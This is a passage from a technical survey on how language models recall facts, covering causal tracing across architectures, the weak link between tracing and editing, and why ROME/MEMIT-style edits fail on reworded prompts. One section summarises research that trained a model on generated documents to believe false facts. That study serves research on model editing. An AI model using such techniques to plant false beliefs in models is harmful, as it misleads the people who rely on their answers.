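Park and Jo also tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in a row of masked tokens over several steps and read the text in both directions. Both had the same early MLP site as the left-to-right models. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it can't have inherited the site from a left-to-right model. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and also showed Qwen's secondary attention effect. The site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts they recalled as confidently as the left-to-right models did.

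Unlike a transformer, Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads or MLP layers. It uses a single type of block, which updates a running summary of the text as each token arrives. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, on 400 facts. Mamba had the same two sites found in transformers, an early one at the last subject token and a late one at the final token. The part of the block that moves information between tokens mattered mainly at the late site, as attention does in transformers. But no part specialized in the early site as MLP layers do in transformers. Mamba therefore resembles transformers more in the order of the stages than in how the components divide the work.

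Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted attention knockout to several Mamba models and used 672 prompts that every model in the main comparison answered correctly. Blocking information flow from the subject to the final token did the most damage in fairly late layers, as in transformers. Blocking the relation harmed GPT-2 most in very early layers but harmed the Mamba models only in later ones.

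This may not mean that the relation arrives later in Mamba, because each block also mixes neighbouring tokens in a separate step that the knockout doesn't block, and the relation's words are often right next to the final token. Endy and colleagues also found that when they stopped the final token from reading itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the right answer's probability rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They have no explanation for this, which is a reason to treat the late-layer results with caution.

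### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single experts help recall facts. The study used causal tracing at the final token, so its results concern late processing and not subject enrichment.

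In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of that layer's effect on facts not used to select it. Substituting the expert's output from a different fact didn't help, and even restoring its original output never brought the right answer back to first place. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the active pair did better than other pairs. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

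Bandarkar and colleagues found experts for particular questions by comparing those a model used in languages where it answered correctly with those it used in languages where it failed. They left out experts that were active for many questions, as well as the first and last layers. Switching off about 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 experts removed 48.0% of its correct answers to the question, while switching off experts chosen for a different question removed 7.3%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off about 17 experts removed 35.5%.

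The selected experts were spread over many layers, and most were specific to one question. Switching off experts chosen by comparing English paraphrases instead of translations removed fewer correct answers (34.5% in GLM), possibly because there were fewer versions to compare. The method works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages and not others, and it was less effective for facts the model knew in most of them. It averages over all the tokens in the question and answer, so it can't show at which stage an expert matters.

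### Larger models and models that reason

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The full DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in Choe and colleagues' comparison. Developers of the leading commercial models at the end of 2026 generally don't publish parameter counts, but those models are probably at least as large as DeepSeek-R1. Experiments on bigger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GLM-4.5-Air, support only broad claims about languages, layers and groups of experts, and don't trace the full sequence from subject enrichment to attribute extraction.

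Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Niwa and colleagues and Choe and colleagues included models trained to do this, but had them complete a sentence immediately. Most of the evidence on recall with reasoning is about the models' answers, not their internal states. Calderon and colleagues considered three ways reasoning might help. It could produce more varied answers, some of them right by chance. It could let the model work out an answer from related facts, such as using Manchester's well-known clubs to guess where a band from the city first played. Or it could help the model retrieve a fact it had stored but couldn't produce directly, which they think is the main way reasoning helps.

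*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning could help a model recall facts. Extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Models don't always make full use of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions, although it was already trained to reason.

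Once a model has written down related facts, later tokens can attend to them, so the final answer may combine facts the model recalls at several points with information it reads from its own text. Mistakes can spread in the same way. In *Thinking to Recall*, false facts in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

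## How far can claims about where facts are stored be trusted?

The claim that GPT-2 XL stores facts in its middle MLP layers depends on how researchers choose prompts, corrupt the subject, restore some of the model's internal states, and average the effects. They then identify the layer with the highest average effect. A different choice at any of these steps can change which layer that is or reduce how much it stands out from the others.

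### Choosing prompts and corrupting the subject

A result about where facts are stored can only apply to the kind of prompt that researchers keep. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) sampled CounterFact for *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, GPT-J completed about a third of the facts correctly, which left 652 facts to study. Correct answers can still include guesses as well as recall, and Saynova and colleagues showed that a set that mixes the two can have a clear peak overall even when most of its individual prompts do not.

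Researchers can replace the subject with a different one of the same token length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a swapped subject. The noise peak was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers the experimenters restored together.

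Part of the gap may exist because swapping two subjects reveals only the effects of what differs between them. Layers that help the model recognize a landmark would then show an effect only in the noise experiment.

Noise may also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. In the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. After noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally guide them brought back the model's full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The study doesn't conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

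Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the form of the noise. They tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and uniform noise. Both had effects large enough to trace. But since every version used noise, the check can't rule out problems caused by noise itself.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a component's output can do damage. The replacement can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their method replaces the output with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

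a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when a replaces the component's output

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular one. If another replacement that ignores the prompt does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. For the median component on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, replacing the output with a* did 11% as much damage as setting it to zero, and 18% as much as using the output for a random other prompt. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the replacement itself. Li and Janson also applied their method to factual recall and report that it identifies the important components better than earlier methods.

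### Measuring the effect

Researchers can measure the probability of the right answer, or how far its score exceeds that of a particular wrong answer. The table shows, for GPT-2 XL, the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token divided by the total effect of restoring them at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by score difference |
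|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When noise was used and effects were measured as score differences, the middle subject tokens together mattered more than the last one. The last token's apparent importance therefore depends partly on the measure. Probabilities may exaggerate it because the same small rise in score barely changes the probability of an unlikely answer but can greatly change that of a likelier one.

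Restoring several neighbouring layers together also makes the peak stand out more. In GPT-2 XL, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them. Either way, the result applies to the group as a whole, not to its middle layer alone.

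The size of the group can also shift the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that groups near either end of the model are cut short. With a nominal group size of ten, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage. When they used smaller groups, many of the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

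### What an average hides

Suppose 70% of prompts have their largest effect at layer 15 and the other 30% at layer 30. The effects below are invented and are in percentage points of recovered probability.

| Prompts | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of prompts | 20 | 2 |
| 30% of prompts | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 14.6 | 7.4 |

Restoring layer 15 has an average effect of 14.6, compared with 7.4 for layer 30, but for three prompts in ten it recovers only a tenth as much as restoring layer 30. A researcher who saw only the averages would name layer 15 as the place where the facts are stored. They couldn't tell whether the prompts form one group or two, because the averages would be the same if every prompt had effects of 14.6 and 7.4.

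The average can even peak at a layer where only a minority of prompts peak. If the model is more confident about the second group, that group's effects might be three times as large, at 6 points for layer 15 and 60 points for layer 30. The average effect is then 15.8 points at layer 15 and 19.4 at layer 30, although 70% of prompts still peak at layer 15. Giving every prompt equal weight, as Saynova and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't show that there are two groups.

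Real peaks vary in much the same way. Hase and colleagues located the peak for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. Many peaks lay outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

If a layer stores a fact, editing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this one fact at a time. They used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers of GPT-J, for example so that the model would place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

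rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. The researchers compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

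They also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

This result is less decisive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers' wider comparison is more informative. It includes MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, as well as four other editing problems, some of which resemble causal tracing more closely. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain.

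| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance added by tracing, across four methods (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Replace "Spain" with a false answer | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Replace "Spain" with the model's answer to the noisy prompt | 0–1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0–0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0–1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 0.3–3.2 |

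Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, an editing task that has little practical use but shares its noisy input and target answer with causal tracing. Even for this task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether facts are so spread out that an edit at any layer reaches part of them. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9% for ROME. Their conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different localization method. All the experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

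Tracing did offer some useful guidance for editing. It drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token's representation rather than another token's.

### Why edits can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that tracing shows which hidden states carry the information needed for the answer, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter that answer. The best place to intervene may therefore differ from where the information came from.

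They also suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing how the model stores it. A layer that adds enough support for "Sweden" can outweigh support for "Spain" from other layers. In their view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

Redundant storage could be part of the explanation, but it isn't enough by itself. If several layers hold copies of a fact, changing one copy should leave the others intact, so a single edit would still have to outweigh them or change something they all depend on.

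Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation of the second kind. The subject's state has to go through several transformations before the model can recall an attribute, so an edit can succeed by changing any necessary transformation, wherever the fact is stored. This fits the paths they found, but they didn't test it with edits. It also doesn't easily account for successful edits in late layers. In LLaMA, processing at the subject's tokens could stop around layer 5 on average, but ROME still worked well at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. Overriding the fact seems a better explanation for those edits, though the two models may differ. A direct test would compare edits to the layers on a fact's path with edits to the layers the path skips, in the same model.

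A successful edit is weak evidence of location for the same reason. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. A simple intervention on these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same intervention on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But once the researchers optimized the intervention for each set, the random heads often worked as well as the ones the probes had identified, and about as well as training the whole model. Changing a single head was also enough for five of 24 heads chosen at random. The experiment shows that even a very small edit can work in several unrelated places, though it tested truthfulness rather than recall of one fact.

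### Can a better localization method help?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the value of localization depends on what it is used to find. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the output, and the researchers suspected that such methods favour components that extract a fact over those that look it up. They therefore searched for the lookup stage directly in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

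For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers chose the MLP layers where a probe's ability to identify the sport rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that directly affected the answer's score, then the MLP layers that acted through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared the results with those of editing other parts of the model.

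When the researchers edited individual athletes' sports, edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Lookup edits also did better on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact facts. The retraining difference did not appear on CounterFact, where the models failed to relearn the facts whichever components the researchers had edited.

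These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. An edit to any of many layers may change the answer to the original prompt, but editing the lookup may be more effective when the question is asked in another form or the model is retrained.

Claims about where facts are stored are hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing localization methods shows only whether they agree. Two studies avoid this problem by teaching models invented facts while allowing only selected weights to change.

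Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, put facts about fictional authors into a random 10% of the output vectors of a model's MLP neurons. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or an equal number of others. Across four removal methods and two models, changing the correct vectors was not statistically significantly better at removing the chosen facts while keeping the rest. In a further experiment, adjusting the wrong vectors brought the MLP outputs about as close to those of a model that had never learned the facts as adjusting the correct ones did.

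Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localization. They stored personal details of invented people in known individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well each removal method's changes picked out the weights that held the targeted details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, a method given the location of the correct weights scored 0.915. The best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well. After further training on other people's details, the method given the location leaked the fewest addresses, but the best existing method was just as resistant to leaking phone and driver's licence numbers.

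Lee and colleagues measured forgetting without retraining the model afterwards, which could explain part of the disagreement. The methods Boglioni and colleagues compared differ in more than location, so location may not explain the whole advantage. Both studies confined the facts to chosen weights, whereas ordinary training can spread them across the model.

### Claims that survive

A claim about where facts are stored can be sound for the prompts that researchers tested even if a broader claim is not. The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

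| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring middle MLP layers at the last subject token recovers more probability lost to noise than restoring attention layers does | Meng and colleagues' experiment |
| Most of those facts have their peak in the middle layers | A separate peak for each fact, not just an average |
| The same layers distinguish one landmark from another | A similar result when another landmark replaces the subject |
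| Those layers are the best place to edit a fact | Edits at many layers, with tests on several kinds of prompt |
| Language models store facts in their middle MLP layers | Evidence about the weights themselves, across relations, wordings and models |

The first claim specifies the model, the facts, the corruption and the measure, so a different result with swapped subjects wouldn't contradict it. The last claim specifies none of these, and it would also have to hold for models without the early MLP site, such as XGLM.

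## Why do edits that pass on standard datasets fail on other prompts?

ROME and its successor MEMIT can change the facts a model recalls, for example by making Michael Jordan's sport baseball. On the standard datasets nearly all such edits succeed, even for rewordings of the original prompt. They fail far more often when someone asks an ordinary question, adds context or asks about a consequence of the new fact. Part of the gap comes from lenient scoring. The rest has several possible causes, because an edit changes only one step in recalling a fact, and other prompts may not use that step in the same way.

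### Writing a fact into an MLP layer

An MLP layer turns its input into neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix W to produce its output. ROME treats the activations as a key k, the output as a value v, and W as a memory in which Wk = v. To change Jordan's sport, Meng and colleagues need a key that stands for Jordan and a value that leads the model to output "baseball".

For the key, k\*, they run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with his name, and average the activations at the last subject token. For the value, v\*, they search for an output at that token that makes the model answer "baseball" but barely changes how it continues "Michael Jordan is a". They then update the matrix:

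W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C summarizes how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and using its inverse limits the damage to other memories. The update has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key k, the layer's output therefore changes by a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk\*. That multiple is

share(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

The share is 1 for the original key. It should stay close to 1 when the prompt about Jordan's sport is reworded, and be close to 0 when the prompt is about someone else.

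MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once and spreads each one over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). At each layer, the update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys for all the edits, R contains the changes still needed in the layer's outputs, and C₀ is a scaled version of C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared errors. Both methods use averaged causal tracing to choose their layers, but it turned out to be a poor predictor of where edits work.

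### What the standard tests measure

The table shows what should happen after the edit to Jordan's sport.

| Prompt | Desired answer | Standard test |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | Baseball | Efficacy |
| "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | Baseball | Generalization |
| "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | Basketball | Locality |
| "Michael Jordan was born in" | Same as before | None |
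| "Does Michael Jordan use a bat in his job?" | Yes | None |

On CounterFact, an edit passes the efficacy test if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The generalization test makes the same comparison on two rewordings of the prompt. The locality test requires the old answer to remain more probable than the new one for neighbouring subjects. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalization and 75.4% for locality. The unedited model scored 78.1% for locality.

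The test is lenient because it compares only the new answer with the old one. An edit from "basketball" to "baseball" passes if "baseball" has a probability of 2% and "basketball" 1%, even if "golf" has 60%. Pass rates also don't show how far the new answer leads the old one, which averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts but only 62.7 on the rewordings.

The other common dataset, zsRE, consists of questions and answers. It judges efficacy and generalization more strictly, because the new answer must be the model's top choice. But it tests locality on a random unrelated fact, which Meng and colleagues concede is not a sensitive measure of damage. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% for efficacy and 89.7% for generalization, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

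### How much of the gap is scoring?

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on QAEdit, a set of ordinary questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing. Average success in Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The usual tests feed the model the correct beginning of an answer while it produces the rest, and cut off its reply at the length of the correct answer. In the paper's more realistic test, the model receives an instruction, writes the whole reply itself and stops on its own, and another language model judges the reply.

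| Method and model | Original question, usual scoring | Original question, realistic scoring | Reworded question, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| ROME, Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7b-chat | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7b | 85.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8b | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

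Realistic scoring lowers success by 29 to 38 percentage points, and rewording the question lowers it by a further 8 to 17. Much of the drop from realistic scoring has little to do with recall. In a separate test on Llama-3-8b without an instruction, ROME's success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% just because the model could keep writing. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

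Edits also often fail when 1,000 are made one after another, because the changes damage earlier edits and the rest of the model. The methods then averaged only 9.3% on QAEdit, and neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% in any model.

### When the wording changes the key

Words after a name can't affect its key because of the causal mask. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan's sport is" give the same key at "Jordan", so ROME changes the layer's output there by the same vector. If the edit works for one prompt but not the other, the difference must arise later in the model. Words before the name can change the key, as in "Which sport is played by Michael Jordan?"

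*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys for statements, questions and instructions about the same fact in Qwen2.5-7B. The keys were similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. But the update can magnify small differences, because C⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which keys vary little.

Suppose that keys have only two numbers and that C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the original key is (1, 0.1) and the reworded prompt's key is (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.995, but the share is only 0.5, so the reworded prompt receives half the edit. If C were the identity matrix, the reworded prompt would receive 99% of it.

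The deviation is the distance between the edit's effects on the original and reworded prompts. In the experiments, replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average deviation from 26.1 to 17.4. This measurement is better evidence than the accompanying proof, which assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where δ is the difference between the keys. The deviation contains that same product, so the assumption would make the deviation almost zero too.

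A changed key may not be enough to make a single edit fail, either. When one fact was edited at a time, the model's accuracy stayed at 90% or higher until the random noise added to the new value reached a size of 92.9. A deviation of 26 is well within that limit, although a systematic error could do more harm than random noise of the same size.

The idea that edits fail because the relation comes before the subject is still only an inference. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. Restoring single outputs at the last subject token recovered an average of 0.04 percentage points of the answer's probability, compared with 2.23 at the end of the prompt. This suggests that earlier relation words have little influence through the subject, though restoring one output at a time can miss effects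 that build up over several layers. A direct test would edit one fact, then compare the probability recovered at the last subject token and the edit's success rate between prompts that put the relation before the subject and prompts that put it after.

### Erasing a fact for one wording

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by erasing facts instead of inserting them. They zeroed the weights of the knowledge neurons they had found for one wording of a question, or for all its wordings. In the table of their results for LLaMA3-8B, "inconsistent" facts are those whose neurons overlapped little between wordings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

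| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on original wording | Success on other wordings | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording almost never worked on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording did work across wordings, but it doubled the perplexity and damaged unrelated answers. A narrow change can therefore miss rewordings, but these results don't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each one. When wordings share few neurons, the fact tends to have more neurons in total, so erasing them all does more damage regardless of what they contain. Erasing the same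 number of random neurons would help to show whether the damage depends on which neurons are erased or only on how many. The method also worked only about a third of the time on the original wording, so we can infer little from these figures about ROME, which edits the layer's whole matrix.

Training on longer passages also makes recall depend on wording. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), models learned new facts by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. They recalled facts from later in the text less well, but putting the original context before the question restored recall.

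### When the old answer comes back

An edit at the last subject token may also leave other sources of the old answer intact. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths, and *Back Attention* describes a late lookup at the relation's tokens. These findings make the explanation plausible, but neither study tested edits.

The closest evidence comes from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers edited a model to name a new US president, but the old answer returned when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. They tried three kinds of added text: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the old answer came back in 37 to 62% of cases after ROME or MEMIT edits. The rate for ordinary prompts is probably much lower, because the researchers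 built the test set from cases that had shown this problem.

They then patched states from the prompt with added text into the prompt without it. At the last subject token, states from early layers made the new answer less likely. At the final token, states from later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The logit lens showed that, with the added text, the new answer built up more weakly at the subject in layers 5 to 15, but the old answer never overtook it there in the early layers. Certain attention heads later brought the old answer to the final token.

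The edit therefore failed at two stages. The added text weakened the new fact at the subject, and later attention heads supplied the old one. It is less certain that those heads recalled the old fact from the weights, because they could have copied it partly from the added text. All three kinds of added text were about the old answer, and at least two contained it word for word.

### One key for many facts

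The key that helps an edit carry over to rewordings can also make it affect other facts. "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Marco Reus is married to" have identical keys at "Reus" because the words that differ come later. *Relation Also Knows* reports that after ROME changed Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gave British answers to questions about his wife and other relationships.

This interference has been demonstrated. Because of the causal mask, an edit at the subject always changes what later layers receive, although those layers may ignore the change if the question is about something else. An alternative is to edit a later MLP layer at the last token of the relation, where the model can use both the subject and the relation. This method beat similar editors by more than 30% on a test of the subject's other facts. But a simple edit at that position also changes the answer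 for other subjects with the same relation, so the method needs an added term to distinguish between subjects.

Editing several facts about one subject creates a conflict. If two edits have the same key but need different values, v₁ and v₂, the matrix can return only one value for that key. If we ignore the need to preserve other memories, the least-squares solution is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may produce neither answer. MEMIT-Merge avoids this by searching for a single value that works for all the subject's new facts.

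*Beyond the Covariance Trap* found that this value is fragile. It could tolerate noise of only 23.3, compared with 92.9 for single edits, so the average deviation of 26.1 exceeded its tolerance. On questions phrased as instructions, MEMIT-Merge's efficacy in Qwen2.5-7B was 75.5%. A new method, RoSE, reached 86.7% by replacing C with the identity matrix and training the value on several forms of the question. Its success on further rewordings was 63.8%, up from 52.8%, with almost no loss of locality. But RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject together, so it doesn't suit updates that arrive over time.

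Edited models also tend to fail on negated prompts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". With all nine editing methods they tested, the models also tended to answer "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". Editing with "is not English" had much the same effect as editing with "is English". The models were also much worse at judging the new fact true or false than at completing the sentence that stated it.

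The researchers suggest that the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" and largely ignores the words between them. This fits how the key works, because "not" comes too late to affect it. But unedited models also sometimes ignore negation, as GPT-2 did on a few CounterFact prompts, so some of the failures may come from the model rather than the edit.

### Reversed and implied facts

A reversed prompt usually has a different subject and therefore a different key. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. They present this as a limitation of ROME but don't measure how often edits fail on reversed prompts. The limitation is consistent with evidence from the reversal curse that models look up facts in one direction.

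Adding a second edit doesn't cover everything a new fact implies. If cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a recipe, the code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs should all change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false facts of this kind into Llama 3.3 70B using AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT that restricts its updates to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of a fact, but the edited models rarely applied the new fact in practical tasks or when reasoning about its consequences.

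The researchers split a long description of each false fact into single-sentence edits so that AlphaEdit would get the same detail as the other methods. Many of those edits presumably concerned the same subject, so interference between them may explain part of the failure. Still, the result shows that inserting the separate statements isn't enough to make the model use them together.

The same study had more success training the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the false fact as true. Models trained this way used the fact in indirectly related tasks and usually defended it when challenged. But training on the documents alone made models bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, the researchers added a marker to each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained to believe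 that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

### What newer editors gain and lose

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides editing into a write problem (what to change) and an address problem (when the change should apply). In ROME, v\* − Wk\* is the write and C⁻¹k\* acts as the address. ROME calculates that address from the key without training it to include rewordings or exclude the subject's other facts.

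ALOE trains the address separately. It adds a gate for each edit to one MLP layer:

output = Wh + Ug(h)

h is the input to W, each column of U is the vector that one edit writes, and g(h) determines how far each gate opens. The training examples include rewordings that should open the gate and questions about the subject's other facts that should not. The table compares the results with those of AlphaEdit and ROME after 839 to 1,301 edits. Locality here means that the model's answers to unrelated prompts stay exactly the same.

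| Method | Model and test | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B, zsRE | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 82% | 13% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 98% | 81% | 33% |
| ROME | Qwen3-8B, zsRE | 98% | 90% | 20% or less |
| ALOE | Three models, three datasets | 96–100% | 22–47% | 98–100% |

AlphaEdit's result on zsRE in Llama-2 is the best case for editing weights directly. It made about 1,300 edits, most of which work for rewordings, with no measured change to unrelated answers. On CounterFact, however, its edits work for few rewordings in Llama-2. In Llama-3.1 they work for rewordings, but they also change most unrelated answers.

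ALOE almost always leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but it fails on most rewordings of the original requests. In a sample from Llama-3.1, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rewordings, so most of these failures occurred because the gate stayed nearly closed. Even when the gate opens, the edit may not produce the right answer in the new sentence.

*EngramEdit* (2026) changes a different kind of memory, made of vectors attached to short sequences of tokens. Different wordings often contain some of the same sequences, so the edits carry over to most of the rewordings tested. Unrelated facts can also share those sequences, so an edit may change those facts too.

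The best results at large scale come from a method that supplies each new fact in the prompt instead of relying on the weights to store it. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train a model once to reason with edited facts, then use a search system to find the relevant fact for each prompt. With 20,000 to 30,000 edited facts, they report 89% success on rewordings and 93% on neighbouring subjects. The method requires a search for every question, and the old fact can remain in the model's weights because the model reads the new one from its prompt.
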